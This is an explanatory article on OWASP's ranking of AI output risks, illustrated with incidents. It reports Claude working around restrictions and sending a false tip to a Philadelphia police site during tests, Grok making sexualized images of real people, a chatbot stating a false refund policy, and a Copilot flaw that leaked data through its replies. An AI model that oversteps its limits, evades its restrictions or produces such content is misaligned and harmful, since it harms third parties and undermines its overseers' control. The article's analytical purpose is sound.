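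Incident data counts for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote by practitioners counts for the rest. The project leaders told ReversingLabs that they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgment. For example, a risk that scored 90 out of 100 in the vote and 10 in the incident data would end with 70 points, while one that scored 20 in the vote and 90 in the data would end with 37.5.

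### Why output handling fell to tenth place

Improper Output Handling, OWASP's entry on passing generated text unsafely to other programs, fell from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent and that output handling was still not safe.

That accounts for only part of the fall. Three risks that ranked below output handling in 2025 did climb past it: Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption (runaway computing costs) and Misinformation. But two others now rank above it even though each dropped a place. One of them, Hidden Context Exposure, has a broader scope than in 2025, which may have helped its ranking. The other, which covers weaknesses in the databases that models search, has the same scope as before.

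Developers may also be controlling the problem better now. Encoding and parameterized queries are old, reliable techniques, and many web development tools encode text automatically. However, OWASP has extended the entry to terminals and to programs that fetch images on their own, where ordinary web encoding does little. Nobody has published a count of how many AI applications handle their outputs correctly, so this explanation is hard to test.

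The problem could also be under-reported. MITRE discourages analysts from using its general entry on unvalidated AI output and asks them to record the underlying flaw instead. If a chatbot sends a script to a browser, the flaw may therefore appear in a vulnerability database as ordinary cross-site scripting, with no sign that a language model wrote the script. A collection of AI incidents could easily omit such a record.

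Finally, earlier editions ranked risks only by vote, while the new one also uses incident data, so output handling's fifth and tenth places come from two different kinds of ranking. Separate vote and incident scores for output handling would help explain the drop, but Invicti and Respan describe how the two compared only for prompt injection, Misinformation and a few other risks. Because the vote has three times the weight of the incident data, practitioners probably ranked output handling low.

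### The "defense effect"

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but by incident count alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, the danger would return if companies stopped spending money and effort on defense.

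The explanation is plausible, but a low count could have other causes. Attackers may rarely try, or companies may not disclose successful attacks. An analyst may also record the result of an attack, such as a data leak, and leave out the prompt injection that caused it. To tell these apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted. A hundred successes would suggest strong defenses if there had been a million attempts, but not if there had been only a thousand.

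Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that defenses explain the low count, unless most of the protection comes from software around the model that limits the damage.

A supposed defense effect could excuse a low count for almost any risk, including output handling, so the explanation needs independent evidence each time.

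The gap was reversed for Misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident data. Respan calls this the widest disagreement on the list. It suggests that checks on whether an answer is true deserve more attention than developers give them. But a false statement that embarrasses a company is more likely to reach the news than a flaw that an engineer repairs internally.

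### Sexualized images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million.

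Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. Both acted under laws on how platforms deal with illegal content.

NIST's Generative AI Profile fits this case best because it suggests filters for harmful and illegal content and specifically mentions analyzing outputs for non-consensual intimate images. OWASP's list has no separate entry for harmful content. Its advice on encoding would not have helped, because the harm came from people seeing the pictures.

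xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but a policy does not inspect an image. The number of images suggests that any filter on the finished pictures was missing, or permitted most of what users asked for. X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such requests without checking what they received. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing.

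Reuters then had reporters submit photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot. It produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in a first round, and in 29 of 43 later in the month. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had become more restrictive, but users could apparently avoid those restrictions by using the chatbot instead.

### Air Canada's refund rule

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its real policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered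 it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The appropriate output control would have been a check against a source, in line with the advice in NIST's profile to compare outputs with known facts. OWASP's 2023 list covered the problem under Overreliance, now called Misinformation. The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, so a grounding check against that page would have had a good chance of catching the contradiction.

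Nothing in the decision indicates that Air Canada had such a check. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. If an employee had written the reply in advance, the fix would have been to correct that text. The case is therefore better evidence about who is liable for a false answer than about how often generative models give one.

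### A reply that could leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and documents. In June 2025, Microsoft confirmed a critical flaw in it, CVE-2025-32711, that researchers at Aim Security had discovered. An outsider could use the flaw to extract an organization's private information through the way the application handled Copilot's reply, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

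OWASP's output handling entry addresses this kind of problem, which a content moderation filter would have been unlikely to flag. Microsoft had controls on both inputs and outputs, but the researchers found a combination that the controls did not cover.

The flaw also shows how broadly the word "incident" can be used. Patel describes the incident data as a record of real harm, but vulnerability databases also list flaws that researchers reported before any known attack. Counting these flaws helps find weak points in software but is less useful for estimating how many people were harmed.

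### Claude's actions on real websites

An output can do damage without anybody reading it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam.

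A false tip can look exactly like a true one, so a filter that examined only the wording would probably have let this one through. The harm came from sending it to a real police force during a test. The closest matches for this incident are OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency and the MITRE ATLAS entries on checking tool requests and requiring human approval. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) summarizes Wilson's advice for such systems: read-only tools, access limited to what the user may do, a checkpoint between the model and other programs, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

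Claude worked around restrictions that Anthropic had in place. It matters whether these were instructions to the model or rules enforced by separate software, because a model can ignore an instruction. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension works like a very strict execution monitor, because it stops every request to a real site without checking the text.

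Some engineers doubt that more checkpoints are the answer. Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time. He wants companies to concentrate on noticing failures quickly and adapting the system. Faster detection would have helped in the Philadelphia case, where the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. But the police would still have received the tip, whereas a rule that allowed the agent to contact only test sites would have stopped it.

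### What incident records leave out

Most companies decide for themselves whether to disclose an AI failure, but some must report certain security problems. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Constantin notes that the law covers products, not the way a company deploys an agent. Neither a chatbot's invented refund rule nor an offensive image produced exactly as a user requested would count as an exploited vulnerability. Many failures of output controls would therefore go unrecorded even with full compliance.

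Other failures go unnoticed. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it, and most customers would not keep a screenshot, complain and bring a claim over a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did.

The records also vary widely in scale. A database might list the Grok images and the Air Canada reply as one incident each, although the first involved millions of outputs and the second a single conversation, so a ranking by number of incidents would give them the same weight. OWASP's use of classifiers adds some uncertainty, because a few misclassified records could noticeably change the count for a rare type of failure. The 1,075 incidents without enough detail to classify, about 14% of the collection, may also differ from the rest.

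Even a perfect count of failures cannot give a failure rate without the total number of outputs. Ten harmful replies would be alarming among 10,000 outputs but remarkably few among a billion. Incident databases also usually omit harmful outputs that a filter blocked, so a company with an excellent filter can have the same empty record as a company whose chatbot nobody attacks.

### Figures from live services

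Operators have this information in their logs but publish little of it. OpenAI reported in November 2024 that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of leading US politicians in the month before the presidential election. This figure counts rejected requests, not finished images that a filter withheld, and it doesn't show how many of the requests were harmless.

Anthropic reports that its weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and that Claude Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. These rates are more useful than figures given without a total, but neither separates correct decisions from mistaken ones.

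An operator could learn much more by having people review a random sample of blocked outputs. With a sample of 400, it could estimate the share that were wrongly blocked to within about five percentage points. Outputs that the filter should have blocked but missed are harder to measure because they are hidden among the far larger number that the service delivered.
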